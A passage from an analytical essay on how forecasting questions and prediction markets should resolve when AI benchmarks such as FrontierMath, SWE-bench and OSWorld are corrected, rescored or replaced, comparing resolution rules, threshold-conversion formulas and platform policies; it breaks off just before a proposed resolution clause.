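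The panel also forecast when a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. METR found that reasonable alternative curves can raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%, or roughly one doubling. At a doubling time of four months, a change of that size would move the date by about four months, far less than the two years between the experts' and superforecasters' medians.

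### Composite indices

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines results from several benchmarks into one score. *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026) introduced a new edition in September, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 53, compared with 61 on an earlier edition. A question asking whether Astra would reach 60, or any other threshold above 53 and up to 61, therefore has the answer yes on the earlier edition and no on v4.3.

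A fixed number is a poor threshold on a composite index because its meaning depends on which benchmarks the index includes and how it weights them. On an ordinary benchmark, by contrast, 60% refers to a share of a specific set of problems. When the makers of an index replace an easy benchmark with a harder one, scores fall, and a threshold of 60 becomes harder to reach even though the wording of the forecast question hasn't changed.

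Epoch AI's Capabilities Index changes less, but more often. It estimates the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together, so new results can slightly alter the scores of old models. METR fits a separate curve to each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the others' results. OpenAI's o1 has a score of 142.3 in one of Epoch AI's tables and 142.7 in a later one. Epoch AI measures recent progress at the frontier at about 14 points a year, so the difference equals about ten days of progress. It would matter only to a question with a threshold almost exactly at a model's score.

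A question about rank avoids part of the problem, because the order of the models stays the same if a new edition lowers every score by eight points or shrinks the whole scale. But a change in the mix of tests can reorder models that are close together. Claude Opus 4.1 led o3 by 114 minutes to 94 on METR's first edition, but o3 led by 121 minutes to 101 on the January edition. Ties are another risk, since Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 when Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.3.

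The gap between two models' scores stays the same only if a revision moves both by the same amount. METR's January edition increased GPT-5's lead over o3 from 44 minutes to 93, so the answer to a question asking whether GPT-5 was at least an hour ahead would have changed from No to Yes. Using the ratio of their time horizons helps somewhat, but the ratio also rose, from about 1.5 to 1.8. GPT-5 ranked above o3 in both editions, and for models that far apart, a question about rank is safer than one about the size of the gap.

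## Which version should the threshold apply to?

When a benchmark changes before a question's deadline, a resolver has five main options: use the edition in force when the question opened, use whatever the named source shows on the deadline, use the official successor, convert the threshold to one of equal difficulty, or annul the question. The opening edition usually works best when a benchmark's makers replace or trim a test, and the named source works best when they correct one. Conversion is rarely accurate enough to settle a close case, even though it seems the fairest option. One common method converts 70% on FrontierMath version 1 to about 94% on version 2, while another method gives no equivalent score.

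### Five rules and the best argument for each

The edition in use when the question opened is the only one forecasters could examine when they made their predictions. If the resolver keeps to it, nobody can change the answer by revising the benchmark. This matters when a funder has a stake in the scores, as OpenAI does with FrontierMath. The resolver still has to decide whether small repairs create a new edition. Epoch AI regraded a Tier 4 problem on 23 January 2026. If that counts as a new edition, the resolver would have to undo the repair for a Tier 4 question that opened on 20 January.

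The easiest rule to apply is to use whatever the named source shows on the deadline. Everyone knows from the start which page will be used, and corrections to it take effect without a ruling. Manifold's market on the best SWE-bench Verified score of 2025 names AI Digest as its source, so its resolver needs only the number AI Digest reports. AI Digest has to make the hard decisions, such as which harnesses to accept.

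The case for the official successor is that forecasters usually care about an ability, and the problems are only a way to measure it. A benchmark's makers can more easily notice than a resolver when the problems have stopped measuring that ability. In Manifold's *Will an AI SWE model score higher than 50% on SWE-bench in 2024?*, the commenter who proposed switching to SWE-bench Verified noted that human reviewers had judged a score of 100% possible on it, unlike on the full set. A threshold of 50% is easier to interpret on a test where 100% is possible.

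Converting the threshold lets the resolver use the new test without making the question easier or harder. Exam boards do something similar when they lower the pass mark for an unusually hard paper.

Annulling the question makes sense if the change has removed what the question was about, because any ruling would reward whoever guessed the benchmark makers' plans. But it also leaves useful forecasts unscored, including those that would have been right on either version.

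### The text or what forecasters expected

People who disagree about these rules often disagree about a resolver's job. Some think a resolver should apply the question's words as written, while others think a resolver should reward the prediction forecasters thought they were making. Metaculus and Polymarket both officially put the text first. A resolver can read the text but has no reliable way to find out what hundreds of traders had in mind.

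The creator of the ARC-AGI-3 market on Manifold leaned toward resolving it according to expectations, and would have kept the original scoring if the data had been public. A "literal reading" of the market, however, pointed to the current leaderboard.

The same disagreement arose, with far more money at stake, over a Polymarket bet on whether the company Strategy would sell bitcoin by the end of May. According to bitbank's *Polymarket、StrategyのBTCの売却の賭けについて公表日をベースに判断*, Strategy sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May but didn't disclose the sale until 1 June. The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* reports that $60 million depended on whether a sale "in May" also had to become public in May. Holders of the UMA token, who settle Polymarket's disputes, went by the disclosure date and ruled No for May. Galaxy Research objected that the answer should have been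 Yes because the sale took place in May.

The same issue arises when a correction raises the score of an existing AI model. Suppose Polymarket's FrontierMath question had closed on 31 May 2026 instead of 30 June. GPT-5.5 Pro came out in April, but its corrected score appeared only in June. The answer would be No by the UMA voters' reasoning, because no public score had reached 60% by the deadline. But it could be Yes by Galaxy Research's reasoning, because the model could already solve well over 60% of the problems when they were stated correctly.

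Traders' expectations don't always settle which version to use either. lmlearning.cn's *FrontierMath 排名* lists version 1 scores of 40.3% for GPT-5.2, 50.0% for GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March, and 52.4% for GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April. A trader who extended that trend to June was predicting version 1 scores. Another trader may have asked whether AI would soon solve most FrontierMath problems, which version 2 measures better. Nobody knows how many traders took each approach, and Polymarket's rules don't specify a version.

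### The rules applied to nine cases

The table shows each question's answer under every rule except annulment, which leaves all the questions without an answer. Five of the questions are invented to fit real revisions. A corrected edition counts as an official successor here if the benchmark's makers issued it.

| Question | Kind of change | Opening edition | Named source on the deadline | Official successor | Converted threshold |
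|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE human baseline by the end of 2019 (invented) | Successor | Yes | Yes | No | Probably Yes |
| o1-mini at 90% on MATH (invented) | Random subset | Unknown | Yes | None | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 75% on MMLU virology (invented) | Curated subset by another group | No | No | None | No, out of reach |
| 50% on SWE-bench in 2024 | Curated subset | No | Unclear | Probably Yes | No |
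| 85% on ARC-AGI for the 2025 grand prize | Successor | Almost certainly No | No | No | No |
| 50% on ARC-AGI-3 before 2027 | Rescoring | Very likely Yes | Yes | None | Very likely Yes |
| An OpenAI model at 60% or 70% on FrontierMath by June 2026 | Correction | Almost certainly No | Very likely Yes | Very likely Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 at five hours on METR's tasks by the end of January 2026 (invented) | New edition with added tasks | No | Yes | Yes | No |
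| GPT-6 Astra at 60 on the Artificial Analysis index (invented) | New edition of a composite index | Yes | No | No | Yes |

In five of the nine rows, at least two rules give opposite answers. Moving to the newest version changes No to Yes for SWE-bench, FrontierMath and METR, and Yes to No for GLUE and the Artificial Analysis index. So neither the opening edition nor the newest one always makes the threshold easier to meet.

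In each of those five rows, the converted threshold gives the same answer as the opening edition. Conversion is meant to do this, but in some rows the match is guaranteed because the resolver converts the threshold using the scores of the very system being judged. Conversion adds information only for a system that nobody has run on the opening edition.

The MMLU row shows a gap in all the rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 91% on the sound virology questions, but none of the rules gives a Yes, because a different research group corrected the answers and MMLU's makers never adopted the corrections. A resolver who wanted to use the better test would have to decide that it was good enough without any official statement.

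### Where each rule breaks down

The original version of a benchmark is of little use once nobody runs it. Developers moved from the full SWE-bench to Verified, and only ARC Prize can test a system on ARC-AGI-1's private tasks. A question that requires a published score usually resolves No without one, even if the latest systems would pass easily. This bias toward No grows with longer deadlines. Epoch AI keeps the old FrontierMath results online under the label "v1, old", but a resolver also needs new results, and someone has to pay for those runs.

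What the named source measures can change after people have traded. In mid-May 2026, a trader who expected the correction of FrontierMath to lift GPT-5.5 Pro past 70% was betting on Epoch AI's timetable and Polymarket's ruling, not on progress in mathematics. The people best able to predict a benchmark's revisions are those who maintain it or work at a company with early access.

A month before version 2 appeared, Epoch AI warned that corrected scores were coming, whereas ARC Prize applied its new scoring for ARC-AGI-3 the day it announced the change. Warning helps people who trade afterwards, but not those who already hold a position and can't sell it at a good price.

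A successor can be much harder than the original, as SuperGLUE was, or have faults of its own. A resolver who had followed OpenAI's recommendations from the full SWE-bench to Verified and then to Pro would have had no recommended test left by July 2026. Returning to Verified would have been unattractive, since Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed". It is also doubtful that OpenAI's view of Pro counts as official, because Scale AI made the test.

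Annulment helps whichever side was about to lose, which gives that side a reason to argue that the question was ambiguous. At the mid-May prices for the 70% threshold, a Yes token cost 25 cents and a No token about 75. If the resolver was about to rule Yes, annulment would save No buyers about 75 cents per token and cost Yes buyers a profit of the same size. If the resolver was about to rule No, annulment would save Yes buyers 25 cents per token.

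The same applies to accuracy records. On the question about the best SWE-bench score before 2025, the community forecast earned a baseline score of 59.1 on Metaculus, where a forecast that reflects no knowledge scores 0. If Metaculus had annulled the question because Verified had replaced the full set, the community would have lost credit for an excellent forecast, and anyone who had been badly wrong would have escaped the penalty.

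### Whether corrections should count differently from successors

There is a stronger case for applying the threshold to a corrected edition than to a successor benchmark. When Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, it left 203 of the 350 problems unchanged and repaired 135 others to match their authors' intent. SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, kept only two of GLUE's nine tasks. Epoch AI's description of FrontierMath, as it stood in January 2026, also fit version 2 better than version 1. The rankings stayed broadly similar, according to the Epoch AI posts copied by Backlist.

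The size of the change is an argument on the other side. GPT-5.5 Pro's score rose 35 points when Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, while BERT's fell only 11.5 when SuperGLUE replaced GLUE. A forecaster who had studied past scores would have been further off after the correction than after the replacement. Epoch AI calls version 2 of FrontierMath a "major update". By contrast, the SWE-bench team reserves the last parts of its software's version number for changes it considers minor, and few people would object if a resolver accepted one of those.

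The case for using the corrected version is stronger when the threshold is above the highest score possible on the original. With a threshold of 70% on FrontierMath version 1, the question would resolve No however capable the systems were, so we would learn almost nothing about AI from the result. With a threshold of 45% or 50%, version 1 could still separate strong systems from weaker ones, so it would be workable to keep using it.

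Mixing the two editions within one question, though, could produce contradictory answers. Suppose a resolver judged the 50% threshold on version 1 and the 60% threshold on version 2. A system that scored 45% on version 1 and 75% on version 2 would fail the 50% threshold but pass the 60% one. All thresholds in a question should therefore use the same edition, even if that changes an answer that the old edition could have settled.

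### How to link two tests

Converting a threshold means finding the score on the new test that requires the same ability as the old threshold. The most direct way is to run the same systems on both tests with the same harness and plot one score against the other. Some systems should score above the old threshold and some below it, because otherwise the conversion depends on extrapolating beyond the data.

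Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a method that doesn't require every system to take every test. They assume that each AI system has one level of ability and each benchmark one level of difficulty, measured on the same scale. The predicted score is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the system's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the system scores 50%. The slope α describes how quickly scores rise with ability, and is lower for a benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard tasks.

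Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because overlapping results connect the tests. If one group of models had been tested only on GLUE and another only on SuperGLUE, nobody could tell whether a low SuperGLUE score came from a hard test or a weak model. The scale is arbitrary, so they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, to 0 and its slope to 1.

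The formula leads directly to a way of converting thresholds. The log-odds of a score p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), written L(p) below. Solving for the ability needed to reach the old threshold and putting it into the formula for the new test gives

L(T_new) = (α_new / α_old) × L(T_old) + α_new × (D_old − D_new)

If the two slopes are equal, conversion adds the same amount to the log-odds of every threshold, and one system with scores on both tests is enough to find that amount. If the slopes differ, conversion requires at least two such systems, preferably with quite different scores.

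Scores from systems tested on both GLUE and SuperGLUE can be used to convert a threshold from one to the other. BERT scored 80.5 on GLUE and 69.0 on SuperGLUE, while DeBERTa scored 90.8 and 90.3. In log-odds, the line through these two pairs of scores has a slope of 1.64, and it puts the equivalent of GLUE's human baseline of 87.1 at about 83 on SuperGLUE. Shifting the baseline by the log-odds difference between BERT's two scores would give 78, and using DeBERTa's difference would give 86.

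SuperGLUE's own human baseline is 89.8, well above the converted 83, so matching the human baseline was harder for AI systems on SuperGLUE than on GLUE. "Equal difficulty" has to be defined for either people or AI, because tasks that are equally hard for people can differ a lot in difficulty for AI. The first two versions of ARC-AGI, for instance, were about equally hard for people but not for AI.

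Two other answers in the table each rely on a single pair of scores and assume equal slopes. GPT-4o scored 16% on the full SWE-bench and 33.2% on Verified, so a 50% threshold on the full benchmark converts to about 72% on Verified, ten points above the best Verified score of 2024. The Tiny Recursive Model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, so 85% on the first converts to about 38% on the second, where the winning contest entry scored 24%. CompressARC, the other program with scores on both ARC tests, fits this conversion well. Its 20% to 34% on ARC-AGI-1 converts to 3% to 5% on ARC-AGI-2, and it scored 4%. But both programs scored far below 85% on ARC-AGI-1, so the converted threshold is a long extrapolation.

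### Limits of the Rosetta Stone model

Ho and colleagues designed their model to follow AI progress over many years, and it is less precise for a single threshold on a single test. Its mean squared error is 0.0098, so it typically misses by about 10 points. An error of that size would be harmless in a chart covering many benchmarks, but it is enough to change the answer to many forecasting questions.

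Some of the error comes from treating ability as a single number. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. A threshold converted from general ability could therefore be too easy for Anthropic's models and too hard for Google's.

The difficulty of a new benchmark is also hard to estimate, and new benchmarks are where a resolver is most likely to need a conversion. Most AI models score close to zero on a new, hard test, and in that range a large difference in ability barely changes the score. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, which would make a forecasting question's converted threshold too low.

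Corrected editions don't fit easily into the model either. Version 1 of FrontierMath was one of the 38 benchmarks, and its faulty problems probably made it look harder than its mathematics was. Ho and colleagues recognize that errors can keep scores below 100%, but their fitted curve still rises to 100%. Adding version 2 as a separate benchmark would count the shared problems twice. The team warns about this effect when a benchmark is split into two similar parts.

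### Two conversions of 70% on FrontierMath

GPT-5.5 Pro scored 52.4% on version 1 of Tiers 1–3 and 87.7% on version 2. Odds make the conversion easier to follow. At 52.4% the odds of a correct answer are 1.10 to 1, and at 87.7% they are 7.13 to 1, about 6.5 times as high. A constant shift in log-odds means that the odds rise by this factor at every level. For a threshold of 70%,

old odds = 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33

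new odds = 2.33 × 6.48 = 15.1

new threshold = 15.1 / 16.1 = 93.8%

A system would need to solve 268 of version 2's 285 private problems, 18 more than GPT-5.5 Pro solved. A two-point error in the 87.7% score, in either direction, would change the converted threshold by only about one point.

The proportional model assumes that version 1 combined sound problems with faulty ones that no system could get right. Every version 1 score is then the same fraction of the version 2 score. GPT-5.5 Pro's two scores put that fraction at 52.4 / 87.7, or 0.597. To reach 70% on version 1, a system would have to score

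0.70 / 0.597 = 117%

on version 2, which is impossible. Using the estimated share of sound problems, about 57%, makes it 122%.

| Version 1 score | Version 2 score with a log-odds shift | Version 2 score with the proportional model |
|---|---|---|
| 36.9% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 79% | 62% |
| 43.8% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 83% | 73% |
| 50% | 87% | 84% |
| 52.4% (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| 60% | 91% | None |
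| 70% | 94% | None |

The proportional model and the log-odds shift agree at 52.4% because they start from the same pair of scores. They stay close at 50% but differ more at scores farther from 52.4%. The AI 2025 survey's result of 40.7%, for example, becomes 68% on version 2 with the proportional model and 82% with the log-odds shift. Either conversion would put the forecasters' median of 40% further below the result.

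The methods disagree because they make different assumptions about the faulty problems. With a log-odds shift, version 1 is simply a harder test than version 2, and a good enough system would eventually solve everything on it. With the proportional model, version 1 has a fixed ceiling. A more general formula covers both cases:

score = c × σ(α × (C − D))

where c is the highest possible score. If only D differs between the editions, the result is the log-odds shift. If only c differs, it is the proportional model.

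The ceiling is much more plausible for FrontierMath. GPT-5.5 Pro can have received credit on at most about 8% of the faulty problems. A system that matched that rate and solved every sound problem would score only about 63% on version 1. A 70% threshold on version 1 therefore almost certainly has no equivalent on the revised version, while a 60% threshold might have one very close to 100%.

However, the proportional model isn't a good general method. Applied to the Tiny Recursive Model's scores, it implies that no system can score above about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, but several have. The proportional model suits two editions that differ only in their faulty items, but a successor is usually harder in other ways.

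Past benchmark data can't be used to determine the right formula either. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted about as well as the S-shaped curve (the line explained 86.8% of the variation and the curve 86.4%). With equal slopes, the straight line adds 35.3 points to every FrontierMath threshold, which would convert 60% into 95.3% and 70% into an impossible 105.3%.

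### Data that could decide between the methods

The clearest test of the two models would be to run a very strong system on version 1. If a system scores 97% on version 2 of Tiers 1–3, the log-odds shift predicts 83% on version 1 and the proportional model predicts 58%. Epoch AI could probably determine which model is right by running GPT-6 Astra once on version 1.

Weaker systems could also help distinguish the log-odds shift from the proportional model. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the log-odds shift predicts a score of about 79% on version 2, and the proportional model predicts 62%. This 17-point difference is far larger than the sampling error on 285 problems. Epoch AI has already published version 2 scores for a selection of notable models, including recent versions of Claude Opus, so the comparison may not need new runs if the existing ones used the same reasoning settings on both versions.

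Results for individual problems would be better still. They would show how often each system got credit on faulty problems, and whether it solved the repaired problems as often as the unchanged ones. If the faulty problems put a ceiling on scores, a stronger system would gain little on them, however much it improved on the sound ones.

Tier 4 allows a rough check, though only with small numbers. Using GPT-5.5 Pro's scores on both editions to convert other systems' version 1 scores gives these predictions:

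| System | Log-odds shift | Proportional model | Actual version 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75% | 70% | 72.5% |
| AI co-mathematician | 83% | 94% | 75.6% |

The two methods do equally well for GPT-5.5. Both give estimates that are too high for Google's system, and the proportional model's is further off. This is only weak evidence for the log-odds shift, because version 2 has just 41 private Tier 4 problems and Google's system ran under different limits on version 1. A resolver who fits a line to pairs of scores also needs systems of clearly different ability. The line through GPT-5.5 Pro and the AI co-mathematician slopes downward, so it would convert a higher threshold on version 1 into a lower one on version 2.

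### Matching the rule to the change

When a successor replaces a benchmark, the resolver should normally keep to the edition in use when the question opened. Successors are usually designed to be harder, and a forecaster who predicted 85% on the old test could not have allowed for that. If nobody runs the old test any more, converting the threshold to the new one is acceptable when all plausible conversion methods give the same resolution. The SWE-bench market on 50% meets that condition, because the log-odds shift and the proportional model both give No. If the methods disagree and nobody can run the old test, it is better to annul the question, even though that is unfair to the side that was ahead.

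When a benchmark has a curated subset, the safest choice is again the version that was current when the question opened, because the selection can make the test much easier. A random sample such as MATH-500 is an exception. A resolver can apply the original threshold to it unless the score is within two or three points of that threshold.

When a benchmark is rescored after a question opens, the threshold should preferably apply to scores under the old rules, if the benchmark's maker publishes enough data to calculate them. Otherwise, the only practical option is to use the current source, as the creator of the ARC-AGI-3 market found. On a composite index, a score such as 60 has little meaning outside its own edition, so the threshold should apply to the edition in use when the question opened. Scores from old editions are usually easy to find.

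When a revision is a correction, there is a stronger case for applying the threshold to the named source's current edition, particularly if faults had put the threshold out of reach. On that basis, both FrontierMath thresholds should resolve Yes. A resolver who gives more weight to the scores traders could see in January could still reasonably rule No, since no OpenAI model had come close to 60% on the earlier version. Another might annul the question on the grounds that a 35-point jump makes version 2 a different test in practice, whatever Epoch AI calls it. None of the platforms' written rules for these questions gave a figure for how large a correction must be to count as a new test, so that is a matter of judgment.

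## Wording a question for revisions, and what platforms do without such wording

When a question leaves the benchmark version unclear, who decides which one counts depends on the platform. The decision falls to administrators on Metaculus, the market's creator on Manifold, holders of the UMA token on Polymarket, and the company itself on Kalshi, a US exchange for bets on events. Question writers can leave less to judgment by stating which version counts and what happens if it changes. Under the clause proposed below, Polymarket's FrontierMath question would have resolved Yes at both the 60% and 70% thresholds, but a slightly stricter rule on corrections would have resolved both to No.

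### What the platforms' rules provide

| Platform | Who decides | Standard | Changes after trading starts | If there is no clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Administrators | The written criteria | Administrators can clarify or edit the text | Annulment, with no scores |
| Manifold | The market's creator, though moderators can step in | The description, as the creator reads it in good faith | The creator can add clarifications | "N/A", which reverses all trades |
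| Polymarket | UMA token holders, if disputes continue | The written rules and any "additional context" | Polymarket can add context, but not change the basic intent | Each token pays 50 cents |
| Kalshi | The exchange | The contract terms and the source they name | Kalshi can clarify, but new terms normally need a filing with its regulator | The exchange sets the payout |

According to the Metaculus FAQ, a question resolves as ambiguous if its meaning is clear but nobody can establish what happened. Metaculus annuls a question if its text is unclear or one of its assumptions has failed, so annulment better fits a benchmark that changes while the question is open. Metaculus also edits open questions, as when it added "Verified version" to its SWE-bench question. Forecasters can respond to an edit, but their earlier forecasts still count for the days they were in effect.

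Polymarket's even split pays 50 cents per share instead of refunding what each buyer paid. At the mid-May prices for the 70% FrontierMath threshold (25 cents for Yes, 75 for No), it would have doubled the Yes buyers' money and cost the No buyers a third of theirs.

Kalshi's standard terms exclude revisions made to the source data after a contract expires. That rule would cover a benchmark correction published a week after the deadline, but not Epoch AI's correction of FrontierMath, which came 18 days before the deadline.

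### One resolver for a whole survey

AI Digest decided every answer in its AI 2025 survey itself, and Manifold copied the questions as markets with AI Digest as the source. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* reproduces the rules on which AI systems count:

- A system may use any tools or software that give it no systematic unfair advantage over the people who set the human score.
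- Its computing must not cost more than the wages of a person doing the same task equally well.
- It may not make several attempts and let the benchmark's own grader pick the best, a method called PASS@k.
- AI Digest can adjust or disqualify a score if contamination substantially raised it.

These rules cover the systems in detail but barely mention benchmark versions. In *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), two of the five benchmark questions specified a set of tasks, and each was resolved using a score that covered fewer tasks than the question specified.

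| Benchmark | Tasks named in the question | Tasks behind the resolving score |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | The original 7 | 5 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | The 40 published in August 2024 | 39 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 369 described, no edition specified | 361, almost certainly from a later edition |

The missing Cybench task made little difference. The best system solved 32 of 39 tasks, or 82%, and would have scored 80% or 82.5% on all 40, compared with a median forecast of 62%. On RE-Bench, the result was 1.13 and the median forecast was 1.1. The full test would have matched the forecast if the two missing tasks had averaged about 1.03, so the forecast may have been slightly too high or too low.

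AI Digest also reversed a decision about a successor framework. One question asked whether OpenAI would report a "High" risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI replaced its risk framework in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues announced that the question would resolve as ambiguous because the new framework tracked these risks differently. By the final review, Epoch AI listed it as Yes. Forecasters had given Yes a median probability of 30%, so they received a poor score on a question that would otherwise not have been scored.

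A single resolver can also leave traders waiting. In Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, traders argued about whether a company's own score counted. Manifold had resolved an earlier market using the 32% that OpenAI reported for o3-mini, while Epoch AI's test of that model gave 11%. One trader expected Manifold to reverse that decision if AI Digest rejected OpenAI's figure. The year-end score was 40.7%, which passed the earlier market's 30% threshold whether or not OpenAI's figure counted.

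### The OSWorld answer

OSWorld gives an AI agent a Linux desktop and everyday jobs, such as adding page numbers to a document. A script checks whether the computer ends up in the right state. The best score at the end of 2024 was 24.5%, and the survey's median forecast for the end of 2025 was 60%. AI Digest first resolved the question at 66.3% and later changed the result to 72.6%.

The 24.5% came from the original OSWorld, the only version at the time. In July 2025 the test's makers released OSWorld-Verified, which XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes as an "in-place upgrade". They fixed about 300 problems, kept the data in the same place and made the Verified results the default leaderboard. They report that they changed mainly the grading scripts, to keep scores comparable. Epoch AI's review of OSWorld found that the update had affected most of the task instructions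 and that the makers had since changed another 10%.

Both resolving scores almost certainly come from OSWorld-Verified, although their sources call the test "OSWorld":

- The 66.3% matches the score that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5. In February 2026, Anthropic changed every "OSWorld" to "OSWorld-Verified" in its document on the next model, Claude Opus 4.6.
- The 72.6% matches a system that Simular (2025) announced on 16 December, two weeks before the deadline. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, compare it with a rival that scored 53.1%, the same figure XLANG Lab gives for that rival on OSWorld-Verified.

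The two names confused other people too. *Checking in on AI-2027* used Verified scores to grade a forecast about the original test until a reader pointed out the difference. It then corrected the label but still treated the two versions as interchangeable.

Scores on the original OSWorld and on OSWorld-Verified were not interchangeable for every system. A trader on Manifold's OSWorld market found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 26% to 28% on the original and almost 36% on Verified. OpenAI's computer-using agent had scored lower on Verified, at about 31%, than on the original, at 36%. If the system that scored 72.6% on Verified had shifted by similar amounts, it would have scored somewhere between 63% and 78% on the original. The forecasters' 60% was probably too low on either version, but a market with separate answers for 60–70% and 70–80% could have resolved to either one, depending on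 which version it used.

Another trader asked whether Verified results should count. Someone who appears to be Eli Lifland, one of the survey's creators, replied that the original should decide. He planned to ask OSWorld's makers for a score and, if that failed, to use his best estimate or resolve N/A. The final figure matches Simular's published score, so AI Digest seems to have accepted the new edition without converting anything. Manifold's market resolved to 70–80% on 17 January. With the earlier 66.3%, it would have resolved to 60–70%.

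The rules on which systems count create more doubt about the 72.6% than the edition does. Simular's system made ten attempts at each task, half with GPT-5 and half with Claude Opus 4.5, and then had GPT-5 choose the best. A trader was right that this was not PASS@k, because GPT-5 chose without access to OSWorld's grader. One of the trader's reasons was that the attempts shared a plan, but Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues describe them as independent. In a smaller test with four attempts, choosing without the grader gave 71.6%, while PASS@k would have given 79.1%.

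The limit on computing costs is harder to meet. One attempt with GPT-5 cost $0.72 on average, so ten cost $7.20. The people who set OSWorld's human score took a median of two minutes per task, and $7.20 for two minutes equals a wage of $216 an hour. Some tasks took people much longer, and if the average was ten minutes, the same cost would equal a more ordinary $43 an hour. How AI Digest applied the limit is unconfirmed. If it had excluded Simular's system, the answer might well have stayed at 66.3%.

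### How bonds and loans handle a revised index

Financial contracts have long depended on numbers that someone else may revise. The US Treasury sells inflation-protected securities, whose principal rises and falls with the consumer price index from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Treasury's regulations set out what happens in four cases:

| What happens to the index | The Treasury's rule |
|---|---|
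| The Bureau revises a published figure | The Treasury keeps using the figure first reported |
| The Bureau moves the index to a new base year | The Treasury uses the old base year for as long as the Bureau publishes it |
| A month's figure does not appear in time | The Treasury announces a substitute based on the latest 12-month change |
| The Bureau discontinues the index, or alters it fundamentally to investors' serious disadvantage | The Treasury consults the Bureau and chooses another index, and its decision is final |

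The Treasury needed the third rule in 2025, when a government shutdown left the Bureau without an index for October.

Many older contracts tied to LIBOR, an interest rate based on what banks reported they would pay to borrow from each other, lacked such rules. They provided only for a short interruption. If LIBOR was missing, someone would ask several banks for quotes, and if that failed, the last published rate would apply. Once LIBOR ended permanently, this fallback would have turned many variable-rate loans into fixed-rate ones.

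US regulators and banks therefore agreed on better fallback clauses before the main dollar rates ended in June 2023. The clauses were triggered when LIBOR's administrator or regulator publicly announced that the rate would end or was no longer representative. The UK regulator announced this for the dollar rates in March 2021, but contracts switched to the replacement only after the rates ended. The clauses listed replacements in order, starting with a rate based on SOFR, which measures the cost of overnight loans backed by Treasury securities. SOFR is usually lower than LIBOR, so the clauses added the median difference over the five years before the announcement, about 0.26 percentage points for three-month loans. In 2022 Congress passed a law that supplied a similar replacement for contracts without a workable clause.

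Writers of forecasting questions can borrow several of these ideas. They can use a public announcement as the trigger, list fallbacks in order, name a final decision-maker, and state that later revisions do not reopen a settled answer.

The conversion methods work less well for AI benchmarks. Moving a price index to a new base year multiplies every figure by the same number, and that number cancels out because the Treasury uses the ratio between two dates. A benchmark correction, however, can raise one system's score and lower another's. LIBOR and SOFR also had years of overlapping daily figures, whereas only a few systems may have scores on both editions of a benchmark.

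A threshold also makes conversion errors more costly. If the adjustment to an interest rate is wrong by 0.05 percentage points, someone with a $100,000 loan pays $50 a year too much or too little, whereas a one-point error in a converted benchmark threshold can make a token worth $1 worthless.

### A clause, piece by piece

A question needs a date or version number to identify a benchmark's edition. A name such as "OSWorld-Verified" is not enough, because its makers have continued to change the instructions. Even within a single edition, about a tenth of OSWorld's tasks depend on live websites, which continue to change.

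**Item count.** If the question states how many items the benchmark has, anyone can check that a published score covers the whole test. This check would have revealed the missing tasks in the AI 2025 survey and OpenAI's use of 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The question should also say whether a score on slightly fewer items counts.

**Source.** The question should name a specific table, because one site may have several. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed a top score of 90.2% overall, but the top score in its table for models without extra coding tools was 86.0%, by Claude Fable 5. A source can also stop updating. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) found in September that the official leaderboard for OSWorld 2.0, the successor benchmark, had not changed since 25 June.

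The clause on revisions should specify whose corrections count and how large they may be. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the test with simulated customers, and 87.8% after Anthropic corrected the tasks and sent its fixes to the benchmark's makers. The fixes may be sound, but a company shouldn't be able to move its own model past an 80% threshold by correcting the test itself. Counting only corrections that the benchmark's makers publish prevents this.

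The simplest rule is that successor versions of a benchmark don't count. A question writer who wants to include them should say who may designate a successor and what happens to the threshold, which the ARC-AGI prize market's successor clause left unclear.

**End of testing.** A question with no rule for a benchmark that nobody runs any more tends to resolve No by default. One small market on Manifold, about when a system will score 95% on OSWorld-Verified, resolves N/A if the makers discontinue or "substantially" modify the benchmark. This rule covers the problem, but because it gives no percentage, traders can't tell whether new instructions for 10% of the tasks would count as substantial.

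The question should name one person or body with no stake in the answer to decide how it resolves. It should also require public rulings while the question is open, so that traders don't have to guess what counts, as they had to with OpenAI's 32%.

### The clause applied to FrontierMath

Here is how the clause could have read when Polymarket opened its question on 29 January 2026:

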